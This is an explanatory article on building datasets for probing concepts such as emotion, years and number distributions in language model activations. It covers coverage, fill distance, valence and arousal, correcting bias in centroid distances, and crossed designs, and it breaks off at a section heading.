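# Dataset coverage for probing concepts in language models: concept values, repeated examples and conceptual distance

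## Probes, concepts and concept values

Probing is a method for studying what a neural network computes internally. A researcher feeds a language model many texts for which the value of some property is known, such as the year a song came out, the language of a sentence or the emotion in a story. The researcher records the numbers that the language model computes for each text and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the property from those numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, use probing to argue that a language model represents a property. They also use it to argue for the stronger claim that the representation has a certain shape, such as a curve for years or a loop for days of the week.

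Those arguments depend on the texts as much as on the model. A dataset of only joyful and miserable stories can't be used to find where the model represents boredom. Coverage is how completely a dataset's examples fill the set of possible values. A study with poor coverage can find a simple geometry that would not hold on a fuller dataset.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) uses activations of 4,096 numbers each. A single number seldom means anything by itself, so researchers look for patterns across the whole vector.

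A probe is a statistical model that predicts the property from an activation. The most common kind is linear and predicts w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The researcher chooses w and b to make the errors small on some of the texts, then scores the probe on the rest. The score is usually R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always guesses the average, and negative for anything worse. Scoring on separate texts is important because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred texts perfectly even if their activations contain no information about the property.

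The researcher therefore needs pairs of activations and concept values. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, built such pairs from a dataset that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark had compiled. After some filtering, the dataset holds 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, each with its release date. Modell fed strings such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody" into Llama 2-7b, an open model from 2023, and kept the activation at the last token. The string doesn't contain the year, so if a probe can predict the year from the activation, the model must have supplied something about it.

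Concept values can also come from the model under study. Bigelow and colleagues showed a model a story one sentence at a time and asked it after each sentence to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Their linear probes then predicted these ratings from activations on the story text alone. A good fit means the activations contain information about the rating the model will give, even if that rating is wrong about the story.

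### From present or absent to a whole range of values

Much of the earlier work treated concepts as binary features that an input either has or lacks. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give floppy ears, the Eiffel Tower and Arabic text as the usual examples. This treatment is based on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model assigns each feature a direction in activation space and adds up the directions of the features present.

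For joy, the matching dataset might contain 500 joyful texts and 500 neutral ones. A researcher averages the model's activations over each set to get two centroids, then subtracts the neutral centroid from the joyful one to get a "joy direction". But any two points lie on a straight line, so this procedure returns a direction regardless of how the model represents mild contentment or grief.

A dataset that samples a whole concept has texts at many values, and so gives many centroids whose relative positions can be compared. The interesting shapes have come from such comparisons. *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists days of the week that form circles, colours that form a surface organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and, in a genome model rather than a language model, the tree of life.

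### A concept as a set of values with a distance

To judge whether a model arranges a concept's values correctly, we need a description of the concept that doesn't come from the model. Modell and colleagues propose a simple one, in which a concept is a metric space. A metric space is a set of values Z with a distance d(z, z′) for every pair of them. The distance is zero only between a value and itself, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third value never makes it shorter.

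The day of the week is an example of a discrete concept, with seven values. The distance between two values can be the number of days separating them in the shorter direction around the week, so Monday to Thursday is 3 and Sunday to Monday is 1. This distance arranges seven otherwise unrelated labels in a loop.

Biological species form a tree, and the distance between two species is the length of the path that joins them through their common ancestors. In a toy tree where rats and whales branch off from "mammal", and mammals and fish branch off from "vertebrate", the distance from rat to whale is two steps and from whale to fish is three.

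Years form a continuous set of values, the interval from 1900 to 1999, with distance measured as the absolute difference. Values between whole years count too, since a song can come out in June 1954. The older kind of feature, which is either present or absent, also fits the definition, as a set with exactly one value. Such a set has no distances between different values, so the question of geometry rarely came up while researchers thought of features this way.

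This way of describing concepts is older than language models. In *Conceptual spaces*, the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors (2000) built a theory of mental representation on geometrical structures of this kind. His *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) presents the theory more briefly. It starts from "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight and pitch, and treats things as more similar the closer together they are. The species tree with path lengths is his example. He also separates the space of human perception from the space of physics, because perceived colour, for example, has a structure that the physical composition of light lacks. A single everyday concept may therefore have more than one defensible distance.

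Gärdenfors and the probing literature use the word "concept" differently, which can be confusing. For Gärdenfors (2024), in *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning*, a concept is a region inside a space, so "dog" covers a range of shapes, sizes, sounds and so on. Bigelow and colleagues keep that usage when they apply his theory to language models. Modell calls the whole space a concept, which is more convenient for questions about coverage. In this usage, emotion is the concept and contentment is one of its values.

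### Valence and arousal

Emotion is a harder case than years because emotions don't come with numbers. Modell and colleagues name emotions as an example of a feature for which even a reasonable first guess at the distance could be difficult to find. The best-known guess comes from the psychologist James Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). It uses two axes, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). Russell argued that emotion words fall roughly on a circle around the point where the axes cross.

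In one of several tests, Russell asked 36 undergraduates to arrange eight emotion terms around a circle, with similar feelings close together and opposite ones facing each other. Ten of them produced exactly the order he had predicted, and the same order appeared in a two-dimensional map computed from the average of all 36. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories, which let Russell compute an angle for each word, such as 7.8° for "happy" and 48.6° for "excited".

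The angle and the circle's radius together give the coordinates. With a radius of 1, valence is the cosine of the angle and arousal is the sine.

| Emotion | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Excitement | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Distress | 135° | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Depression | 225° | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Contentment | 315° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The angle for happy was measured, while the other four are the positions that Russell's theory assigns. The simplest distance between two emotions is the straight line across the plane, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in valence and arousal. Excitement and contentment, which differ only in arousal, are 1.41 apart. Excitement and depression, on opposite sides of the circle, are 2 apart.

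These numbers are less certain than they look. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026), a paper on emotion in images, puts contentment at valence 0.75 and arousal 0.22, which moves it from the calm half of the plane to the activated half. It also uses a third axis, dominance, for how much in control a person feels. Russell read the earlier studies as showing that axes beyond the first two explain only a small part of how similar people judge emotion words to be, though that part might still matter to a language model.

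### What an activation contains

No text carries an emotion and nothing else. It also has a topic, a length, a narrator and a style, and the activation reflects all of it. A simple model of this is

x = f(z) + e

where x is the activation, z is the concept value, f(z) is the model's representation of that value, and e is the contribution of everything else in the text. As z runs over all its possible values, f(z) traces out a curve or a surface, which is the representation manifold. A researcher who probes for emotion wants f and observes only x.

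This is Modell's model in simpler notation. He also makes the important assumption that z and e are independent, so knowing a text's emotion doesn't help predict its topic or length. Under that assumption, the average activation of all texts with value z is f(z) plus a constant that is the same for every z. The differences between centroids therefore equal the differences between the representations f(z).

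Suppose activations had only two numbers, with f(excitement) = (1, 0) and f(contentment) = (−1, 0), and that a text about football adds (0, 2) while a text about gardening adds nothing. If each emotion has half its texts on each topic, the centroids are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and their difference is (2, 0), the correct emotion direction. If all the excited texts are about football and all the contented ones are about gardening, the centroids are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 2), half of which comes from football. A linear probe would do very well on this second dataset, including on new texts from the same source.

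The additive model also assumes that f(z) is the same in every context. If a model represents excitement one way in dialogue and another way in narration, there is no single f(z) to find, and a centroid averages the two representations. The additive model is a reasonable starting point and fits Modell's experiments on years well enough to be useful, but it can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

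### Five claims about a representation

Papers on probing often treat at least five different claims as one finding when they move from "the model represents valence" to a statement about geometry. One made-up example is enough to distinguish most of these claims. Let z be valence, from −1 to 1, and let the model represent it as f(z) = (z, z²), a parabola.

The weakest claim is that the value can be decoded, meaning that a probe can predict z from the activations on texts it was not fitted to. This claim holds for the parabola, because a linear probe with weights (1, 0) recovers z exactly.

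The claim that the value lies along a direction goes further, because it means that all the representations sit on one straight line. The parabola doesn't meet this condition, since z = 0 lands at (0, 0) while both extremes land at height 1. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that the representations lie on a straight line, although readers often assume it does. A dataset with only very pleasant and very unpleasant texts can't show this either, because the line through its two centroids, (−1, 1) and (1, 1), misses everything in between. Modell and colleagues give a reason why a model might curve its representations like this. A later layer can extract both z and z² from the parabola with linear operations, but only z from a straight line. Their results on years fit this account. In Llama 2-7b, a linear probe can predict the release year, and other linear probes can roughly separate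 the individual decades, which would not be possible if the years lay on a single straight line.

Another claim is that the representations form a particular shape (an open curve, a loop, a branching tree or a sheet) with the values in the right order on it. The parabola fits this claim, since it is an open curve running from unpleasant to pleasant. The years of the twentieth century also fit it in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, where Modell and colleagues found a bent curve with the years almost perfectly in order (rank correlation above 0.99). Two-dimensional plots can mislead about shape. Days of the week and months in Mistral 7B look like circles in two dimensions, but Modell and colleagues found that in three dimensions the loop weaves up and down.

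For a manifold to preserve distance as well as order, equal steps in the concept should have equal lengths along it. On the parabola, the step from 0 to 0.5 has length 0.57 and the step from 0.5 to 1 has length 0.91, so the distances are wrong even though the shape is right. In GPT-2, recent years are also further apart than early ones.

The last claim, which the first four don't imply, is that the model uses the representation. The standard evidence is steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and checks whether the output changes. For 1,400 works, Modell added the vector for a target year to the activation at the end of the work's title, then measured how likely the model was to complete a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, fell sharply after layer 15 and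 was gone by layer 20. Probe accuracy, however, rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the year could still be decoded in later layers where changing it at that token had no effect. One plausible reason is that the model had already copied the information to other tokens. A weakness of steering is that a large enough added vector may change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

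To support these claims, a dataset should contain all the values of the concept, or enough of them to leave no large gaps. It should contain several independent examples of each value, because a single text isn't enough to separate f(z) from e. There should also be a distance between values, defined without looking at the activations being tested. The claims differ in how much of this they require.

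| Claim | All values? | Several examples of each? | A distance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value can be decoded | Only the values the claim is about | Yes | No for labels such as days; a numerical scale for regression |
| The value lies along a direction | The extremes and values between them | Yes | The order of the values |
| The values form a certain shape | Yes | Yes | Which values are neighbours |
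| Distances in the model match conceptual distances | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every pair compared |
| The model uses the representation | The values the researcher steers towards | Yes | No, but an intervention on the model |

The entries in the middle column differ in how many examples they need per value. A regression on years can use one song per date if f is smooth, because songs from neighbouring dates can substitute for one another. A study that compares the centroids of twelve emotion words can't use neighbouring values this way. If its only text for "contentment" is about gardening, the centroid for contentment will also reflect gardening.

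## What it means to cover a concept

The claim that a dataset covers valence and arousal could mean that its texts reach both ends of each scale, leave no large gap between the ends, or include combinations of valence and arousal as well as each scale on its own. A dataset can meet one of these criteria but not another.

### Ends, holes and combinations

For valence alone, on the scale from −1 to 1, a dataset of miserable and ecstatic texts reaches both ends but has a hole between them. A dataset that runs from neutral to ecstatic in small steps has no hole, but it omits every unpleasant value. Checking the lowest and highest valence in a dataset reveals a missing end but not a hole.

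Missing combinations are easier to overlook, because the natural check is a separate histogram of each scale. Suppose a researcher divides each scale into eight bands, making 64 cells, and has texts for every cell except the 16 that are both unpleasant and calm. The unpleasant bands still contain texts about anger and fear, and the calm bands still contain texts about serenity, so neither histogram has an empty band. But the dataset has no texts about boredom, gloom or exhaustion.

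Eight cells are enough to fill every band of both histograms if they lie along the diagonal from calm and pleasant to activated and unpleasant. In such a dataset, arousal always rises as valence falls, so a probe for either one also predicts the other.

### Fill distance

Fill distance puts a number on the largest gap. For every possible concept value z, find the nearest value in the dataset and note how far away it is. The fill distance h is the largest of these distances:

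h = max over z in Z of [ min over s in S of d(z, s) ]

Z is the set of possible values, S is the set of values in the dataset, and d is the conceptual distance. If the dataset contains every possible value, h is 0.

A dataset with only the valences −1 and 1 has a fill distance of 1, because 0 is 1 away from both. A dataset that densely fills the range from 0 to 1 also has a fill distance of 1, because −1 is 1 away from the nearest value in the dataset. A dataset with the five values −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 has a fill distance of 0.25. Holes in the range and missing ends can both increase fill distance, so we can't tell from fill distance alone which of them a dataset has.

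On the valence-arousal square, the eight bands make cells with sides of 0.25. If the dataset has one value at the centre of each cell, the points furthest from any value are the cell corners, which are half a diagonal away: 0.25 × √2 / 2, or about 0.18. With a third scale, such as dominance, the cells become cubes and this distance increases to 0.25 × √3 / 2, or about 0.22.

| Scales | Cells | Fill distance | Texts at 50 per cell |
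|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.13 | 400 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.18 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 512 | 0.22 | 25,600 |

Adding the third scale multiplies the number of texts by eight and still leaves larger gaps. To get back to 0.18, the researcher would need ten bands per scale, or 1,000 cells and 50,000 texts.

The dataset without calm, unpleasant texts has 48 of its 64 cells filled, but its fill distance is 1.13 because the corner at (−1, −1) is that far from the nearest filled centre, at (−0.875, 0.125). A single empty cell raises the fill distance from 0.18 to 0.25 if it is in the interior, and to 0.40 if it is in a corner, where it has fewer neighbours.

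Real texts don't land exactly on the centres. If each cell has one text somewhere inside it, the guarantee weakens to a full diagonal, 0.35. Smaller cells would help only if the ratings were precise enough to assign texts to them. *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013) gives average ratings on nine-point scales, mostly from 18 to 30 people per word. One point on these scales is 0.25 on the scale from −1 to 1, which is the width of one cell. The standard deviation of a word's arousal ratings was 2.30 on average, so the mean of 20 ratings is uncertain by about 2.30 / √20, or half a point. With cells half as wide, a researcher often couldn't tell which cell a word belonged to.

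A small fill distance is useful if the model's representation f changes smoothly. If f changes by at most L per unit of conceptual distance, the representation of any missing value lies within L × h of the representation of some value in the dataset. For the parabola f(z) = (z, z²), L is about 2.24. With a fill distance of 0.25, the representation of every missing value is therefore within 0.56 of a known one. With a fill distance of 1, the bound is 2.24, which is wider than the whole parabola and rules out very little. Nobody knows L for a language model in advance, and it could be large in some regions and small in others.

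Related evidence comes from the molecular regression experiments in *On minimizing the training set fill distance in machine learning regression* (2023), where training sets with smaller fill distances gave smaller maximum errors on the remaining molecules. The theory behind this result concerns only the maximum expected error, which also depends on how uncertain the labels are and how well the model fits its training data. Fill distance does not account for how many examples each value has, so it is the same with one text per cell as with 500.

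### Lists, lines, planes and open sets

There are only seven days of the week, so a researcher can count the missing ones. Fill distance is less informative here because it can stay the same when more days are missing. It is one day for a dataset missing only Wednesday, and also for a collection of business emails missing both Saturday and Sunday, since Saturday is next to Friday and Sunday is next to Monday.

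Time is continuous, so no dataset can contain every point in it. The 29,503 works that Modell used, from 1950 to 2020, average more than one per day, but they could still leave gaps. Without the works from the 1980s, the fill distance would be five years, because the middle of the decade is five years from either edge. Without the works from 2010 onwards, it would be about ten years, because the dataset has no works after 2020. The fill distance also depends on which years the claim is about. For a claim about the whole twentieth century, a dataset that starts in 1950 has a fill distance of 50 years, however many works it contains.

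For the valence-arousal plane, the researcher has to decide whether the possible values fill a square or only the disc inside it. On Russell's circle, valence and arousal can't both be −1, because that corner of the square is 1.41 from the centre and the circle's radius is 1. A dataset that filled the whole disc would have a fill distance of 0 if the disc is the set of possible values, and 0.41 if the square is. Only 52 of the square's 64 cells have their centres inside the disc, so at 50 texts per cell, choosing the disc reduces the number of texts from 3,200 to 2,600. Neither choice is obviously right, but a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the study states which one it used.

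Emotion words are even harder to cover because there is no agreed list of them. Warriner and colleagues estimate that even their unusually long list contains only a quarter to a half of the words a person knows. One solution is to fix a list, such as Russell's 28 words, and make claims only about that list. Another is to place each word on the valence-arousal plane and measure the fill distance there, but this treats words with similar coordinates as interchangeable. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a dataset with many texts expressing anger and none expressing fear could still have a small fill distance. A partial check is to count the words on someone else's list that have no close equivalent on the first. If the same kind of people compiled both lists, though, both may omit the same words.

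### A concept whose values researchers can generate

A researcher who uses numbers instead of emotions can produce a text for almost any concept value. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, comma-separated sequences of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose mean and standard deviation they chose. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The concept value is the mean and standard deviation together, and drawing a new sequence from the same distribution gives another example of that value.

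They first varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Then they fixed the mean at 500 and varied the standard deviation from 20 to 200. In each case the activations formed a smooth curve with a substantial bend.

The intermediate means mattered when Sarfati and colleagues tried to steer the model. They took activations from sequences with a mean of 300 and moved them in a straight line towards the centroid for 700. When the model's predictions reached a mean of 500, their standard deviation was much larger than the intended 100. Moving the activations along a curve fitted through the centroids of the intermediate means kept it close to 100. Fitting that curve required data for the intermediate means, while the straight line needed data only for the two extremes.

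Together, the two series form a cross in the plane of means and standard deviations, covering each quantity but few of the combinations. If both ranges ran from −1 to 1, the furthest corners would be about 1 away from the nearest sampled value. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the cross was enough to predict the centroid for a combination outside it. They started from the centroid at the middle of the cross, added the shifts produced by changing the mean and the standard deviation separately, and compared the result with the centroid of real sequences with that combination. The two didn't match, and the researchers suggest that the mean and standard deviation may interact, so that the effect of changing one depends on the other. For this concept and this model, covering each dimension alone was not enough, at least for a simple additive prediction. Valence and arousal may not interact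 in the same way, but testing whether they do would require a dataset that includes their combinations.

Even when values are generated, the texts scatter slightly around each one. The average of a hundred numbers with a standard deviation of 100 typically misses the intended mean by about 10. Some combinations of mean and standard deviation also don't exist. Sarfati and colleagues replaced any number outside the range from 0 to 999 with the nearest limit. With an intended mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 200, about two fifths of the numbers would become 999, and the sequence would no longer have the intended mean or standard deviation. A larger dataset could not fill this gap, because it is in the concept itself.

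Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous values like these are harder to find in natural language. A researcher can ask for a story with valence −0.6 and arousal 0.4, but has no formula that produces one.

### The thin regions of valence and arousal

Existing word ratings cover some parts of the valence-arousal plane much better than others. Warriner and colleagues found that very pleasant and very unpleasant words are more arousing than neutral ones, so plotting arousal against valence gives a U shape. Only 20% of the words had an average arousal above the midpoint of the scale. That is still about 2,800 words, but fewer of them are neutral in valence than if they were spread evenly.

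The U-shaped relationship between valence and arousal is weak. The correlation between them was 0.27 among clearly pleasant words and −0.29 among clearly unpleasant ones, so valence accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in arousal within each group. There are also calm, unpleasant words, such as "sad", whose average arousal was 3.49 out of 9, well below the midpoint.

Averaging may leave the outermost cells empty even if individual raters use the whole scale, because an average can reach the end of a scale only if nearly everyone chooses the end. Warriner and colleagues began each list with ten words chosen to show raters the entire range. For arousal, these ran from "statue" at 2.82 to "sex" at 7.60, which is −0.55 to 0.65 on the scale from −1 to 1. Averaging can also make a cell look fuller than it is. People disagreed more about the valence of neutral words than about very pleasant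 or unpleasant ones. If half the raters give a word 2 and the other half give it 8, its average is a neutral 5, although nobody found it neutral.

Ratings of pictures show a similar pattern. Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, analysed average ratings of 956 photographs from a standard collection for emotion research. Arousal rose towards both ends of the valence scale, forming a V that was steeper on the unpleasant side. They warned that the choice of pictures alone could produce such a V. If a collection has few pictures that are arousing but neutral, and few that are calm but pleasant or unpleasant, its ratings will form a V even if valence and arousal are independent in the people who look at the pictures.

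They therefore turned to a study in which 131 students rated only 16 of the photographs, chosen to cover the plane evenly. The V disappeared, and a nearly flat straight line fitted best. This supports their warning, but the smaller study also used different rating scales, so the choice of pictures may not explain the whole change. A weak V returned when 167 students rated nine abstract paintings, one for each combination of low, medium and high valence and arousal.

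In two of the datasets, people recorded their feelings several times a day for a week or more, so the results didn't depend on which pictures were chosen. The best model was again V-shaped, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in arousal, compared with 34% for the 956 photographs. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because averaging the photograph ratings over many people removes much of the variation due to differences between individuals. Kuppens and colleagues concluded that feelings tend to be more arousing when they are more pleasant or unpleasant, but that any combination of pleasantness and arousal can occur. Serenity is pleasant and calm, boredom is unpleasant and calm, and surprise can be arousing before a person knows whether the news is good or bad.

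### Finding out where a gap comes from

An empty cell in a dataset can have at least three causes. The researcher may have missed texts that exist or that someone could write. The language may lack a word for the value, although a sentence or a story could convey it. Or the value may be impossible, like the number sequence with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 200.

The first step is to try to fill the cell. For high arousal and neutral valence, a writer might describe a man who hears a crash in the next room and jumps up, not yet knowing what fell. Several writers should write texts like this on different topics, and raters who don't know the target should judge their valence and arousal. If the ratings consistently fall in the intended cell, the gap was in the dataset. The researcher should look at individual ratings as well as averages, because a text that half the raters find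 thrilling and half find horrible can average to neutral valence without filling the cell.

Kuppens and colleagues had six emotion researchers rate 45 candidate paintings, and from these they found nine that covered every combination of valence and arousal they wanted. One, by Delaunay, combined neutral valence with high arousal. A shortage of such pictures in a collection therefore doesn't show that they can't exist.

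The researcher can check whether the gap is in the vocabulary by comparing ratings of single words with ratings of longer texts. If no words fall in the cell but some stories do, the language has no common word for the value but can still express it. The gap is then unavoidable in a study of emotion words, but the researcher can fill it by using stories.

If every text written to fill the cell ends up in another one, the researcher can next check people's reports of their own feelings. If some people report feeling both highly activated and neutral, the value exists and the texts didn't convey it. If nobody does, the researcher has some reason to remove the region from the set of possible values and calculate the fill distance over the rest. Rarity alone isn't a reason to remove it, since a researcher can deliberately collect more examples of a rare value.

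A failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, and its result applies mainly to the people who took part. *On the Relationship Between Valence and Arousal in Samples Across the Globe* (2022) compared 8,590 people's reports of a remembered moment across 33 societies. In the pooled data, arousal rose with pleasant valence but not with unpleasant valence, so the two were neither independent nor related by a symmetric V. Valence accounted for 5% of the variation in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing. A combination of valence and arousal that is rare in one of these samples could be common in the other.

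## Several examples for each value

Under the additive model x = f(z) + e, a single text isn't enough to separate the concept from everything else, because any vector could be f(z), with e making up the rest. Running the same text through the language model again doesn't help, because it computes the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Brain researchers can show a person the same picture twice and get two different measurements, because the scanner and the brain are noisy. In a language model, e comes entirely from the text, so a new example has to be a new text.

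A second text with the same value makes it possible to estimate the nuisance variance. Suppose one text is about a contented man pruning roses and the other is about a contented woman reading on a train. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels f(contentment) and leaves the difference between the two values of e. On average, half the squared length of that difference equals the total nuisance variance T, the variance of e summed over all the numbers in the activation. Averaging n independent texts reduces the nuisance variance of the centroid to T/n, or T/100 for 100 texts.

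### The independence assumption

Averaging removes only the part of e that varies from text to text among texts with the same value. If m(z) is the average of e over all texts with value z, then the centroid approaches

f(z) + m(z)

as the number of texts grows. Under Modell's assumption that the concept value and everything else in the text are independent, m(z) is the same for every z and cancels when the researcher subtracts one centroid from another.

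The assumption fails if all the sad texts are about death, just as it failed when all the excited texts were about football. Suppose each activation has two numbers, with f(joy) = (1, 0) and f(sadness) = (−1, 0), and a text about death adds (0, 3). If no joyful text is about death, the centroids are (1, 0) and (−1, 3), and the squared distance between them is 13 instead of the true 4. Collecting 10,000 more sad texts about death would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

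If a share p of the sad texts and a share q of the joyful texts are about death, the error in the second number is 3(p − q). The shares therefore have to match, but they don't have to be zero. Removing every text about death works only if no other topic, such as divorce, takes its place.

Ordinary writing probably violates the assumption, since people write about death more often in sad texts than in joyful ones. To balance the dataset, a researcher needs sad texts about other things, such as a lost job, and texts about death that aren't sad, such as a funny story about the reading of a will. The balanced dataset still preserves a real association that the model has learned between sadness and death. If the activations for a sad text about a lost job also shift in the direction associated with death, that shift is part of f(sadness).

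Years have a milder form of the same problem. If songs made up a larger share of the recent works in Modell's dataset than of the older ones, the centroids for recent years would also contain more of whatever distinguishes songs from books.

### Why centroids look too far apart

Even with independence, a finite number of texts makes distances between centroids too large on average. Let D = f(z₁) − f(z₂) be the true difference between two values, and let the dataset have n₁ examples of one and n₂ of the other. The difference between the centroids is D + u, where u is the difference between the average nuisance contributions of the two sets of texts. Its squared length is

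‖D + u‖² = ‖D‖² + 2 D·u + ‖u‖²

Under independence u averages to zero, and so does the middle term. The last term is a squared length, so it can't be negative and errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If the texts are independent of one another, its average is the variance of one centroid plus the variance of the other, T/n₁ + T/n₂. Therefore

expected squared distance = ‖D‖² + T(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

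With T = 100, the formula gives these results:

| Examples of the two values | True squared distance 4 | True squared distance 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 204 | 200 |
| 5 and 5 | 44 | 40 |
| 5 and 100 | 25 | 21 |
| 100 and 100 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

If a T of 100 is spread evenly over 4,096 numbers, each number has a standard deviation of only 0.16.

The row with 5 and 100 examples is the most misleading in practice. A researcher with 100 texts for most emotions and 5 for boredom would find boredom far from everything else and might conclude that the model represents it unusually. Even if the model represented boredom and gloom identically, the expected squared distance between them would be 21, compared with 6 for two well-sampled emotions that do differ.

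When every value has the same number of examples and the same T, all the squared distances increase by the same amount. Their order survives, but their ratios don't. With 100 examples each, true values of 4 and 16 would appear as 6 and 18, so a ratio of 4 becomes a ratio of 3. Equal counts may not be enough even for the order, because T can differ between values. If the texts about boredom vary more than the texts about grief, the boredom centroid is noisier at the same n. (Unequal counts can also distort the curves and surfaces that researchers fit to activations.)

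In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) derived the corresponding formula for brain recordings and warned that a condition with fewer trials will look systematically further from the others. They also simulated four conditions that differed only in noise, with a noise correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. They compared two theories, one that grouped condition 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and another that grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. An ordinary analysis favoured the first theory in 76.8% of the simulations, although the data supported neither.

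Something similar could happen with texts. Suppose someone writes the joyful and contented texts by changing the endings of one set of stories, and takes the texts about grief from elsewhere. Much of the nuisance variation then cancels between joy and contentment, so the two emotions look close together partly because their texts share stories.

### Removing the bias with two halves

The bias comes from multiplying u by itself. To avoid this, the researcher splits the texts for each value at random into halves A and B and computes the difference between the two centroids in each half separately. The dot product of the two differences is the split-half estimate:

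(D + u_A) · (D + u_B) = ‖D‖² + D·u_A + D·u_B + u_A·u_B

If the halves are independent, all three terms containing u average to zero and the expected result is ‖D‖². In the example, this is 4 whether both values have 100 examples or one has only 5.

Caplette and Lippé (2026), in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*, show that the same estimate equals the average squared distance between half-centroids of different values, one from each half, minus the average squared distance between the two half-centroids of the same value. With 100 examples per value, each half-centroid averages 50 texts. The expected squared distance is then 4 + 100(1/50 + 1/50) = 8 between different values and 4 between halves of the same value. The distance between halves of the same value comes only from nuisance variation, so subtracting it leaves the true squared distance of 4.

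Caplette and Lippé also propose a version that adds the distances between different values within the same half. It was slightly more consistent between sessions than the usual estimate on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, and more accurate in simulations. This version requires a random split. If half A held one author's texts and half B another's, the joyful and sad texts in half A would share that author's style, and the within-half distances would be too small.

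The split-half estimate comes from representational similarity analysis, a method neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with theories and computer models. The researcher computes a table of the distances between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli, then checks how well it matches the table a theory predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*). Any error in the distances therefore affects the comparison. *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016) gives another reason to prefer distances computed from independent parts of the data: they have a meaningful zero. Ordinary distances between noisy centroids are almost never zero, even when the representations are identical. In that case the split-half estimate is centred on zero, so it is negative about half the time. Replacing the negative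 results with zero brings back some of the bias.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues found that with two halves, the part of the variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise is twice as large as for the ordinary estimate. With ten parts, averaging over all pairs of different parts, it is only 11% larger. The error also depends on how many directions the nuisance variation occupies. If T = 100 is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, an estimate from 5 examples of one value and 100 of the other is typically off by about 0.7. If a few topics and styles account for most of the variation, so that it occupies only 50 directions, all unrelated to the emotion, the typical error is about 6. That is larger than the true value of 4, so the estimate is too imprecise to be useful, even though it is correct on average. With 100 examples of each value, the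 typical error falls to about 0.6.

Neuroscientists often rescale the activity first so that noisy directions count for less. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) gives the exact definition. For a language model, rescaling would reduce the influence of directions that mostly reflect topic. It also changes the measurement from a plain length to something closer to how easily a linear probe could tell the two values apart. Rescaling requires an estimate of how all 4,096 numbers vary together.

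Correlations between centroids are harder to correct. Noise biases them towards zero, and Caplette and Lippé note that splitting the data reduces this bias but doesn't fully remove it. Cosine similarity, which is common in work on language models, has a related problem because noise makes each centroid longer than it should be.

### Crossed and nested designs

Splitting the texts in half doesn't correct for the sad texts all being about death. The sad texts in both halves are about death, so the difference between the centroids is (2, −3) in each half, and the dot product is still 13. The researcher has to fix this when building the dataset.

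In a crossed design, every value appears with every topic and every format. In a nested design, each value has its own topics or formats. For example, the sad texts might all be obituaries and the joyful ones holiday postcards. Crossing doesn't have to require more texts. Twelve emotions, ten topics and five formats make 600 combinations. Two texts for each combination make 1,200 texts, the same number as in a nested dataset with 100 texts per emotion.

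If the additive model holds, topic and format contribute the same amount to every centroid in a fully crossed design, so they cancel when one centroid is subtracted from another. This also reduces the bias in ordinary distances. If topic and format account for 80 of the 100 units of nuisance variance, only the remaining 20 contribute to the bias. With 100 examples per value, the bias falls from 2 to 0.4.

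A crossed design also lets a researcher check the additive model. The researcher can compute the difference between joy and sadness from texts about death alone, then from texts about football alone, and so on. Under the additive model, these differences should agree apart from noise. If they don't, the representation of the emotion depends on the topic. A nested design can't reveal this, because each topic appears with only one emotion.

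However, some combinations of topic and emotion are hard to write. A contented text about torture will probably contain something unusual, such as a cruel narrator, that other contented texts lack. When a combination is impossible, dropping the topic for every emotion is better than leaving one cell empty, because an empty cell makes the topic shares unequal across emotions again.

### A hundred fillings of one template

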